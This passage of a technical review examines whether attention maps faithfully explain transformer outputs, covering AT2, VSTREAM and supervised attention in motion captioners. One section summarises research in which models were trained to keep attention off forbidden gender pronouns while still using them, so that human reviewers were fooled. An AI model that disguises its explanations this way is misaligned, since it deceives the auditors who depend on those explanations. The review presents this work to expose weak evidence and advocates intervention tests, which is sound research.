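After that, a new example needs no ablations. AT2 multiplies the attention weights by the stored coefficients and adds up the results. Even when it had to recalculate the weights because the model had not saved them, this took less than half as long as one run of Llama-3.1-8B over the text.

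Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on summaries and answers to questions, using the top-5 drop and the datamodeling score. AT2 consistently beat the plain average and did about as well as a surrogate fitted to many ablations of each example. The plain average did especially badly in Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, where AT2 still worked. In one example, Phi answered a question about a football game and listed field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. AT2 gave high scores to tokens related to that statement, while the plain average gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

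AT2 was also used on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model from the Qwen2.5 family, to find which of the model's written thoughts influenced its answer. This is the closest evidence for the motion captioner, which is also a Qwen2.5 model. The largest coefficients were spread over many layers in this model and in Llama, but were mostly in the middle layers in Phi. No fixed rule, such as "use the last layer" or "use the early layers", would have picked the right layers for all three models.

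*Citation Failure* (2025) separately tested AT2 as a way to find the passages that support an answer. Attention-based methods worked better for Llama models than for Qwen models. With Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, they did worse on the paper's controlled benchmark than asking the model to name its sources. This is a reason to test AT2 on the captioner before relying on it. It doesn't contradict the earlier results, because finding a passage that supports an answer is a different task from finding one that influenced it.

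### What learned coefficients can't fix

AT2 still uses only attention weights from the output to the text, so it can't separate the evidence for one possible word from the evidence for another, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

They also point out that AT2 ignores interactions between tokens in the input. In a motion description, this could put the score on the wrong block. If the model gets information about the right elbow through the [Left Shoulder] header, hiding the right-elbow block lowers the probability of "right", but AT2 measures attention on the left shoulder. Changing a head's coefficient raises or lowers its contribution to every block, so it can't move credit from one block to another.

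A high datamodeling score is also a narrower result than "faithful" may suggest. AT2 learns to predict the effect of hiding random halves of a text, and the score tests it on the same kind of change. It may be worse at predicting the effect of replacing a moving arm in the description with a still one.

### The extension to images

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to vision-language models that reason in writing about an image. Single patches of an image mean little alone, so the method, called VSTREAM, first groups them into 16 to 128 regions, such as an object or a piece of text. It then learns one coefficient per head by hiding random regions. Training used 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, as AT2 did, and took about 4.5 hours on one graphics processor.

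The results include figures for the plain average. These are for Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged over five kinds of task.

| Method | Datamodeling score | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| AttnLRP, a gradient-based method | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| VSTREAM | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

Random scores reach 0.31, although one would expect about 0, probably because the scores are all positive. When more regions remain visible, the sum of their scores is larger and the model is more likely to repeat its original output. A map in one uniform colour would also score above 0 for this reason. The plain average of 0.40 is therefore only a little better than having no information about the regions, and anyone who reports a datamodeling score should also report the score for random or uniform colours.

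VSTREAM averages the attention within a region, whereas AT2 adds it up, and VSTREAM depends more on suitable training data. AT2 did about as well after training on general instructions as on the task itself, but VSTREAM's score on documents fell from 0.70 to 0.54 after training only on mathematical problems. Training on a mixture of all five kinds of task restored its performance. Kang and colleagues also replaced the linear formula with small neural networks, which were no more accurate.

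Kang and colleagues trained only on examples that the model had answered correctly, which would be a problem for motion captions. When they compared predicted with actual ablation effects, the match stayed stable through correct chains of reasoning but got worse about a fifth of the way through incorrect ones. They present this as an early warning of failure, and it may be useful as one, but it also means that the map is less reliable for wrong answers, which are the ones people most want explained.

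### Which method is worth the cost

The methods differ in how much work they need before the first map and how much they need for each map after that.

| Method | Preparation | Extra work per example | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attention | None | Almost none | Attention weights |
| Grad-ELLM | Choosing the number of layers | Part of a backward pass | Attention weights, value vectors and gradients |
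| Value zeroing | None | Many runs | Control over value vectors |
| ContextCite | None | Usually 32 to 256 runs | Output probabilities |
| AT2 | About 64,000 runs | Less than one run | Attention weights |

*Tokengeist* (2026), which traces influences through long conversations with AI agents, used 64 runs for each ContextCite call. At that rate, preparing AT2 takes as much compute as applying ContextCite to 1,000 examples, so AT2 isn't worth the compute for mapping only a few dozen clips.

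Motion descriptions have only 14 blocks, so direct tests take unusually few runs. Deleting each block once takes 14 runs, and deleting each of the 87 lines in the waving clip takes 87. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few calls are enough to approximate the effects of all single deletions, which matters for texts with thousands of parts but hardly for 14 blocks. If the caption stays fixed, each run gives the probabilities of all its words, so maps for "waves", "right" and "hand" take no more runs than a map for one of them.

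For a published figure with two heatmaps, it is therefore sensible to run the deletions and print their results next to the attention. At 64 runs per clip, building a surrogate for both clips would take less than three minutes, even if each run took the 1.15 seconds that Zhang and colleagues needed to write a complete caption. AT2 makes more sense for mapping many thousands of clips, or for a tool that has to show a map as soon as the caption appears.

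### Training AT2 on motion descriptions

Nobody seems to have trained AT2 or a similar method on motion descriptions. AT2 is available as a Python package on PyPI, with ready-made coefficients for a few popular models and training scripts for others. The captioner would need its own coefficients, because fine-tuning changed its attention.

The 14 blocks are the natural parts to score. Hiding single tokens, as AT2 normally does in training, can change a number instead of removing it. For example, hiding the first digit of "117°" leaves "17°", which describes an almost straight elbow. Hiding whole blocks avoids this problem, and VSTREAM shows that training on larger units can work. The instruction and the line giving the clip's length should stay visible throughout.

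The examples should come from clips that the captioner has not trained on, since it may have partly memorized the captions it trained on and depend less on those clips' descriptions. An 80% training split leaves about 2,900 of HumanML3D's motions, which would allow 2,000 for fitting the coefficients and 900 for testing them. A clip and its mirror image should stay in the same group. Both groups should include incorrect captions, given VSTREAM's results on incorrect answers.

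The captioner writes one caption per clip. Each of the 32 ablations then hides a random selection of blocks and records the probability of every word in that caption. As with attention maps, single content words such as "waves" make better targets than the whole sentence. For "right", the outcome should again be the log odds against "left". All 64,000 runs would take at most about 20 hours on one H200 processor, and probably much less, because scoring a finished caption is faster than writing one.

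Choosing how many blocks to hide is harder. Hiding each with probability 1/2 removes seven of the 14 on average, which leaves the captioner with half a body, an input it never saw in training. Hiding each with probability 1/5 removes only about three, but both right-arm blocks then disappear together in just 4% of ablations, compared with 25% at the higher rate. If the two blocks can replace each other, that is too rare to measure their joint effect in any one clip, though 2,000 clips together would provide many such cases. It would be worth training at both rates to see whether the coefficients agree.

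The evaluation on the test clips should compare AT2's scores with the plain average, random scores and each block's token count. Moving joints take up more text and usually matter more for a caption, so token count might predict the effects of deletions quite well. If AT2 reached a datamodeling score of 0.70 and the token count reached 0.65, most of AT2's success would have little to do with attention. The top-k drop should use one or two blocks, because five would be more than a third of the description.

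AT2 should then be tested on edits it was not trained on, such as replacing one arm's segments with "static" lines. If its scores also predict which of these edits change the caption, they reflect more than the effect of missing text on the captioner.

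## Models trained to attend where people would look

Researchers can shape a model's attention during training so that it falls where a person would look. In 2023 and 2024, Karim Radouane and colleagues built three motion captioners this way. The captioners attend to frames or body parts, not text. None learned from labels for when an action starts or ends, so hand-marked times are a fair test of their timing.

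### Attention that only moves forward

Radouane, Tchechmedjiev and colleagues (2023), in *Motion2Language, Unsupervised Learning of Synchronized Semantic Motion Segmentation*, wanted a captioner that writes each word as the matching movement happens. Ordinary attention did not produce this timing. Their encoder was a GRU, a recurrent network that processes the frames in order and keeps a running summary. In one clip, someone pushes something in frames 11 to 20, but the attention peaked at the end of the clip. By then the summary already included the push, so the model could describe it without attending to earlier frames.

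They made two changes. They replaced the GRU encoder with a small network that processes each frame separately, and they restricted attention to a window whose centre can only move forward:

pₜ = pₜ₋₁ + (T − 1 − pₜ₋₁) × s

Here p is the centre of the window, T is the number of frames, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes for each word. In a clip of 61 frames with the window centred on frame 20, an s of 0.25 moves the centre to frame 30. Frames more than five away from the centre get a weight of exactly zero. The only training signal is the human captions.

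To test the timing, the team marked the actions in 68 clips from KIT-ML, a dataset of captioned motion recordings, and used three measures to score the 35 clips that every model had captioned correctly. Suppose an action lasts 20 frames and the model's attention window covers only 10 of those frames. Intersection over prediction is then 100%, because the whole window lies inside the action, while intersection over union is 50%, because the window misses half of the action. The third measure is whether the centre of the window falls inside the action. BLEU, in the second column, measures overlap with human captions on the full test set.

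| Encoder | BLEU | Intersection over union | Intersection over prediction | Centre inside action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame by frame | 31.6 | 45.97 | 79.47 | 89.05 |
| Frame by frame, deeper | 32.1 | 55.92 | 82.06 | 88.09 |
| GRU | 30.2 | 5.01 | 21.90 | 6.67 |

The captions are about equally good, but the timing of the attention is very different. Radouane and colleagues give no score for a randomly placed window, which would matter for long actions because an action that fills half a clip contains a random frame half the time. The GRU's 6.67 is probably well below chance, which fits their explanation that it attends too late.

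The design relies on captions reporting actions in order, so "sits down after walking" would cause problems because it names the later action first. The narrow window also makes it hard to count repeated movements such as steps, as the paper acknowledges.

### A dictionary of body parts

The next captioner also attends to parts of the body. Radouane, Lagarde and colleagues (2023), in *Guided Attention for Interpretable Motion Captioning*, which appeared at a conference in 2024, divided the skeleton into two arms, two legs, the torso and the "root", which carries the path of the whole body. For each word, the model computes

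c = Σₖ Σᵢ Γₖ αᵢₖ Pᵢₖ

where Pᵢₖ is the vector for body part i at frame k, Γₖ is the weight on the frame and αᵢₖ is the weight on the part. The frame weights follow a bell curve whose centre and width the model learns. A gate between 0 and 1 then decides how much the word draws on the movement and how much on the caption so far.

Besides the captions, training used a short hand-written dictionary. It assigns words such as "throw" and "punch" to the arms, "kick" and "squat" to the legs, "bend" and "bow" to the torso, and "forward" and "circle" to the root. When a training caption contains one of these words, an extra loss penalises attention to the wrong parts. Another loss pushes the gate towards 1 for words about movement and towards 0 for words such as "the".

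The extra losses changed caption quality only a little. On HumanML3D, BLEU rose from 24.0 to 25.0 with the gate loss alone and to 24.4 with both losses. On KIT-ML, both losses raised BLEU from 23.6 to 24.4, but weighting them more heavily lowered it to 22.0.

To measure agreement on body parts, Radouane and colleagues plotted which part received the most attention each time the model wrote a given word. The peak for "throw" sometimes fell on the left leg without the dictionary loss, but was always on the arms with it. Since the dictionary lists "throw" under arms, this mainly shows that the loss had its intended effect. "Turns" is not in the dictionary, yet across 203 uses its attention peak was often on the root, which is a sensible place for it. A model trained on HumanML3D without the body-part loss also attended to suitable limbs for many words, and in several examples it picked the correct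 arm or leg. Models trained on the smaller KIT-ML dataset still needed the dictionary.

The evidence on timing consists of examples. For one kick, the model attended to frames 20 to 26, and the researchers placed the kick at frames 19 to 28, so the intersection over prediction is 100% and the intersection over union is 70%. There is no average over the test set for timing or body parts.

### Narrow windows in a transformer

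*Transformer with Controlled Attention for Synchronous Motion Captioning* (Radouane, Ranwez and colleagues, 2024) applies the forward-moving window to a transformer with one encoder layer and one decoder layer. Masks let each frame attend only to its neighbours and each word attend only to frames near a learned centre. Two extra losses keep the first centre near the start of the clip and penalise any later centre that is not at least one frame after the previous one.

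They marked action times in a set of HumanML3D test clips with at least two actions each, and checked whether the frame with the most attention fell within the correct action's time span.

| Frames allowed on each side | BLEU | Intersection over prediction | Peak inside action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26.6 | 67.96 | 78.48 |
| 20 | 27.1 | 60.55 | 71.55 |
| No limit | 26.5 | 39.96 | 46.98 |

The captions are again about equally good whether or not the attention has the right timing. In one clip without masks, attention for "turns" peaked at frame 21, although the person turned between frames 41 and 59. The ordering losses were active in that run, so keeping the words in order was not enough to get the timing right.

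Extra layers largely undo the benefit. With three layers, the masked model's peak was inside the action only 49.06% of the time. Each layer lets a frame collect information from neighbours that have already collected it from theirs, so with a limit of 20 frames per layer, three layers let a frame draw on others up to 60 frames away in either direction. The motion-description captioner has 28 layers and no such masks, so this method is unlikely to work on it without a large change to the model.

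### Finding the action without reading attention

*Hierarchical Motion Captioning Utilizing External Text Data Source* (2025) still used the guided captioner as a baseline, but several newer systems output the timing directly. *Zero-Shot Open-Vocabulary Human Motion Grounding with Test-Time Training* (2025) uses a language model to split a description into actions, then adjusts a soft mask over the recording to find each one. *Fine-grained Human Motion Understanding with Language Models* (2026) trains a model on questions about start times, end times and order. If that model outputs a start time of 2.4 seconds for an action, anyone can check it against the recording without interpreting a heatmap.

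*FineMoLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) matches phrases to frames with optimal transport, a method that finds the best overall way to distribute a fixed total weight from one set to another. Each frame gives out an equal share of the weight, each phrase receives an equal share, and the method favors matches between frames and phrases with similar learned vectors. A spare entry absorbs frames that the caption doesn't mention. The training data pairs whole clips with whole captions, without timestamps.

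Wang and colleagues compared the method's alignments with hand-made ones for 30 clips. The mean error per cell was 0.225 × 10⁻², against 0.296 × 10⁻² for GPT-5.2 given rendered frames and 0.347 × 10⁻² for dividing each clip equally among its phrases. In a typical clip of 50 frames and five phrases, these errors put roughly 28%, 37% and 43% of the material in the wrong place. So the method is clearly better than an even split, but far from exact. Replacing the simple text encoder with one that uses self-attention raised the error to 0.275 × 10⁻². Wang and colleagues suspect self-attention mixed the phrases together, much as extra layers mixed the frames in the captioner.

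*HUMAN-TCI* (2026), a system that finds motions matching a text query, still uses attention plots as evidence. It lets each limb attend to frames of the torso. In its plots for nine queries, attention peaks at moments such as the top of a jump, and the paper concludes that the model anchors limbs to meaningful torso states. A striking pose at the peak is a reason to suspect this, but nine plots can't establish it without a score or an intervention.

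### What agreement with the movement establishes

If a captioning model generates "sits down" while attending to the frames in which the person sits down, the attention map is useful for locating the action. Someone searching a long recording can jump to those frames and check them without knowing how the model chose its words.

Those frames may not have determined the word. The model may have recognised the chair-height pose at the end of the clip, or written "sits down" because many training captions continue "walks forward and" that way. Testing this means changing the frames (for example, by keeping the person standing) or blocking attention to them, then checking whether "sits" becomes less likely. MotionCLR reports a comparable test for generated motion, but the three captioning papers evaluate only where their frame weights fall.

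The GRU results show that poor agreement can also be misleading. The GRU's attention was concentrated on vectors from after the action because those vectors contained a summary of it. The caption may have depended on the vectors with the highest weights, but a person who read those weights as showing when the action happened would still have been wrong. A map can therefore agree with the movement without being faithful, or disagree with it while correctly showing which vectors the model used.

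The guided captioner was tested with one useful intervention, on its gate. With the gate forced to 1, so that the gated input came entirely from the movement, the model wrote "punching boxing and moving hands around" instead of "a person is boxing with both hands". The subject disappeared, which suggests that the gate controls where words like "a person" come from. The same kind of experiment on the body-part weights would have provided much more evidence about "throw" than the plots do.

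Radouane and colleagues define interpretability in that paper as "a correspondence between learned attention mechanisms and human attention perception". In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this is plausibility.

### Whether supervision closes the gap

Text classifiers offer a cleaner test of supervised attention, because people have highlighted the words that justify each label. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, added a training loss that rewards attention for overlapping with those highlights. On restaurant reviews and posts labelled for hate speech, this moved the attention maps closer to the highlights without reducing accuracy. On pairs of sentences that may contradict each other, accuracy fell, which they attribute to odd instructions to the annotators.

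They say that different maps can produce the same prediction, and treat this as an opportunity to choose a plausible one. They do not claim that the maps became more faithful. Choosing a plausible map is reasonable if the aim is to help people follow a decision, but the map is weak evidence about the model because other maps could have produced the same prediction.

*Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (Diederich, 2025) divides text into blocks of related words and penalises attention between blocks. The penalty in layer ℓ is proportional to (ℓ/11)⁵, with layers numbered from 0 to 11, so it is about 2% of full strength in layer 5 and 62% in layer 10. In a small GPT-2 model, this penalty raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 7.57 to 7.87. Applying it at full strength in every layer raised perplexity to 9.27.

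Diederich argues that explanations made after training only approximate a model, whereas here the constraint shapes the attention the model computes with. That attention contributes directly to the next layer, so "there is no gap between explanation and mechanism". Displaying it also takes no extra computation, and every input goes through the same constrained layers.

The attention weights in these models are part of the mechanism, but they leave out the value vectors, the residual path and the mixing of information in earlier layers. The same is true of any ordinary transformer, including the one behind the waving map. The penalty doesn't change this, and its schedule deliberately leaves the early layers almost free to mix information across blocks.

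The penalty is also too weak to guarantee that attention follows the blocks. The recommended model scored 0.194 on a measure where higher scores mean attention follows them more closely, compared with 0.119 for a model with no penalty and 0.509 for one with the penalty at full strength throughout. Diederich presents the low score as useful flexibility, which may be right for predicting text, but it is hard to reconcile with the promise of guaranteed structure.

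In a worked example from Diederich, for a sentence that begins "The neural network detected suspicious activity", the last token put 58.4% of its final-layer attention on the block "The neural network". Diederich concludes that the model grounds its decision in the subject. But that block includes the first token of the text, where Ran-Milo and colleagues found a large attention sink in GPT-2, so the example may show little more than the sink. Diederich acknowledges that nobody has yet validated the interpretive value of these patterns, and proposes having experts judge them. That would measure plausibility, so such studies would also need deletions or knockouts.

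A better argument for building attention in is that a hard limit restricts what the model can use, which a penalty doesn't do. In the *Motion2Language* model with the frame-by-frame encoder, a frame outside the window has a weight of zero, and its content can't have passed into the frames inside. If the window for "sits" covers frames 40 to 49, frame 10 did not contribute directly to that word. Frame 10 may still have influenced it through the words already written, and the map doesn't show what the model did with frames 40 to 49.

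### Attention trained to look innocent

A loss can also train attention to hide something. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, chose a set of forbidden words for each task and added the penalty

R = −λ log(1 − a)

where a is the total attention on those words. At a = 0.5 and λ = 1 the penalty is 0.69, and it shrinks towards zero as the attention does. Nothing in it stops the model from using the words.

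In the clearest case, a model had to label biographies as male or female, and the labels came from the pronouns. A BiLSTM, the type of network Jain and Wallace tested, was 100% accurate with 96.8% of its attention on the pronouns. After training with the penalty, it was still 100% accurate with less than 0.000001% of its attention on them. A model trained without the pronouns reached only 63.3% accuracy, so the penalised model must have been using them.

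The BiLSTM kept its accuracy mainly by moving information from the pronouns into neighbouring vectors. It still got more than 99% right when Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining attention on the pronouns to zero. A simpler model that can't pass information between words fell to about 50% in the same test. That model had made the pronouns' vectors much longer, which offset the drop in its attention on them. The attention had fallen from 99.2% to 0.8%, and a vector 124 times as long would fully make up for that.

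Disguising which words a model relies on was harder in translation, which is closer to captioning. Reducing attention on the matching English words from 20.6% to 7.0% lowered BLEU slightly, from 24.4 to 23.7, but reducing it to 1.1% lowered BLEU to 20.6.

They then showed three graduate students attention maps from models that sort doctors into physicians and surgeons partly by gender. With the original attention, the students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the manipulated attention, they thought it had influenced none, although the models were about as accurate. The students also rated the manipulated maps almost as trustworthy as the originals, at 2.67 out of 4 compared with 3.00. The sample is small, but the result is hardly surprising, since the manipulated maps no longer highlighted any words about gender.

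The body-part loss in the guided captioner has an honest purpose, but it works in a similar way. It penalises attention in the wrong place without specifying how the model should avoid the penalty. The captioner has fewer ways around the penalty than a BiLSTM because it encodes each body part and frame separately, and its encoder keeps every number in a vector between −1 and 1, which limits how far a long vector can compensate for a small attention weight. It is unknown whether the captioner got around the penalty anyway.

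Anyone who offers an attention map as evidence should say what the training rewarded. If the loss included attention, a reassuring map may only show that the model learned to produce such maps. An auditor also needs access to the model, because deleting the pronouns or the right-arm lines from the description and rerunning the model can reveal a dependence on them that the map doesn't show.

### Choosing a design for the job

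Zhang and colleagues trained their captioner only on the words of the captions, so it was not trained to attend to the right arm. Red on the right arm is therefore somewhat more informative than it would be from a model trained with a dictionary loss. Each segment in their model also gives a joint, an angle and a time interval, whereas a frame-based map might show only frames 20 to 26 and perhaps a leg. But without supervision or masks, there is no reason to expect the attention for "sits" to fall on the segments in which the person sits.

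A system trained to align words with frames is the better choice for locating an action. Comparing its output with hand-marked times on a few dozen clips shows how far to trust it. Faithfulness hardly matters for this purpose. The test clips should include some with incorrect captions, which the *Motion2Language* evaluation left out. Motion descriptions can help afterwards, since their segments already contain start and end times.

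Supervised attention can make errors harder to find. If a captioner writes "kick" for a clip of someone punching, a body-part loss tied to the word "kick" encourages it to attend to the legs, and the map will make the mistake look well founded. Before supervision, a peak on the left leg for "throw" was at least a warning. Unsupervised attention over a motion description still gives such warnings, and editing the text can show which of them matter.

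Radouane and colleagues suggest athletic performance and rehabilitation as uses for their first captioner, and Zhang and colleagues compare their descriptions to clinical gait analysis, which tracks how the hip, knee and ankle bend during walking. Neither team tested its system on a clinical or coaching decision. For such uses, the motion description is more useful than an attention map over it. Suppose a model generates a report that a patient's left knee bends too little, and the description gives a peak of 38°. A clinician can check that number against the recording, then raise the peak to 60° in the recording, regenerate the text and see whether the judgement changes. If it doesn't, the judgement didn't depend on the knee in the way described in the report, even if the attention map highlighted the knee.
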